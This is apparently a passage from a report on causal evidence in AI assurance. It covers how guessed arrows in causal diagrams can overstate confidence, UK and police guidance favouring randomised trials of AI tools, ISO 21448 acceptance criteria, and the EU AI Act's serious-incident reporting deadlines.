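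A causal diagram can also make a weak case look stronger than it is, because a guessed arrow looks the same as one confirmed by an experiment. For example, the AI Robustness tool's finding of significant bias depended on a causal order that the user supplied. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each defeater, along with the underlying assumptions. A team could do the same for a causal diagram by stating the source of each arrow, listing the important missing arrows as side-claims, and reporting a sensitivity analysis for them.

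### What official guidance asks for

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, comes closest to recommending causal evidence about deployed systems. It tells evaluators of public-sector AI to consider experiments first, such as randomising who gets a system, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. If an experiment isn't feasible, evaluators can use other comparison groups or test a detailed theory of how the system produces its results. The guidance leaves out benchmark tests and technical assessments of models, so it covers only part of what an assurance case may contain.

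HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the government's general guide to evaluation, includes this document in its supplementary guidance. The College of Policing likewise tells police forces that a randomised trial is the most robust way to evaluate an AI tool's impact. Both bodies recommend experiments but do not make them a condition of using AI.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires numerical acceptance criteria and targets for showing that a system meets them, according to Burton. A manufacturer could meet such a target by measuring a failure rate, without estimating the effect of any particular safeguard. Other standards for cars and aircraft software require more assurance work when the risk is higher, but Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for the most advanced AI models.

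European law ties the reporting of serious AI incidents to causation. The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link to the system or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect link sufficient, such as when a wrong AI analysis leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a 10-day limit for reporting a death that the model is reasonably suspected of causing.

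These thresholds are low because one aim of reporting, according to the European Commission, is to detect risks early. A provider that had to prove causation before reporting could delay for months. None of these documents requires a developer to show by experiment that a safeguard reduces the failures it is meant to prevent.
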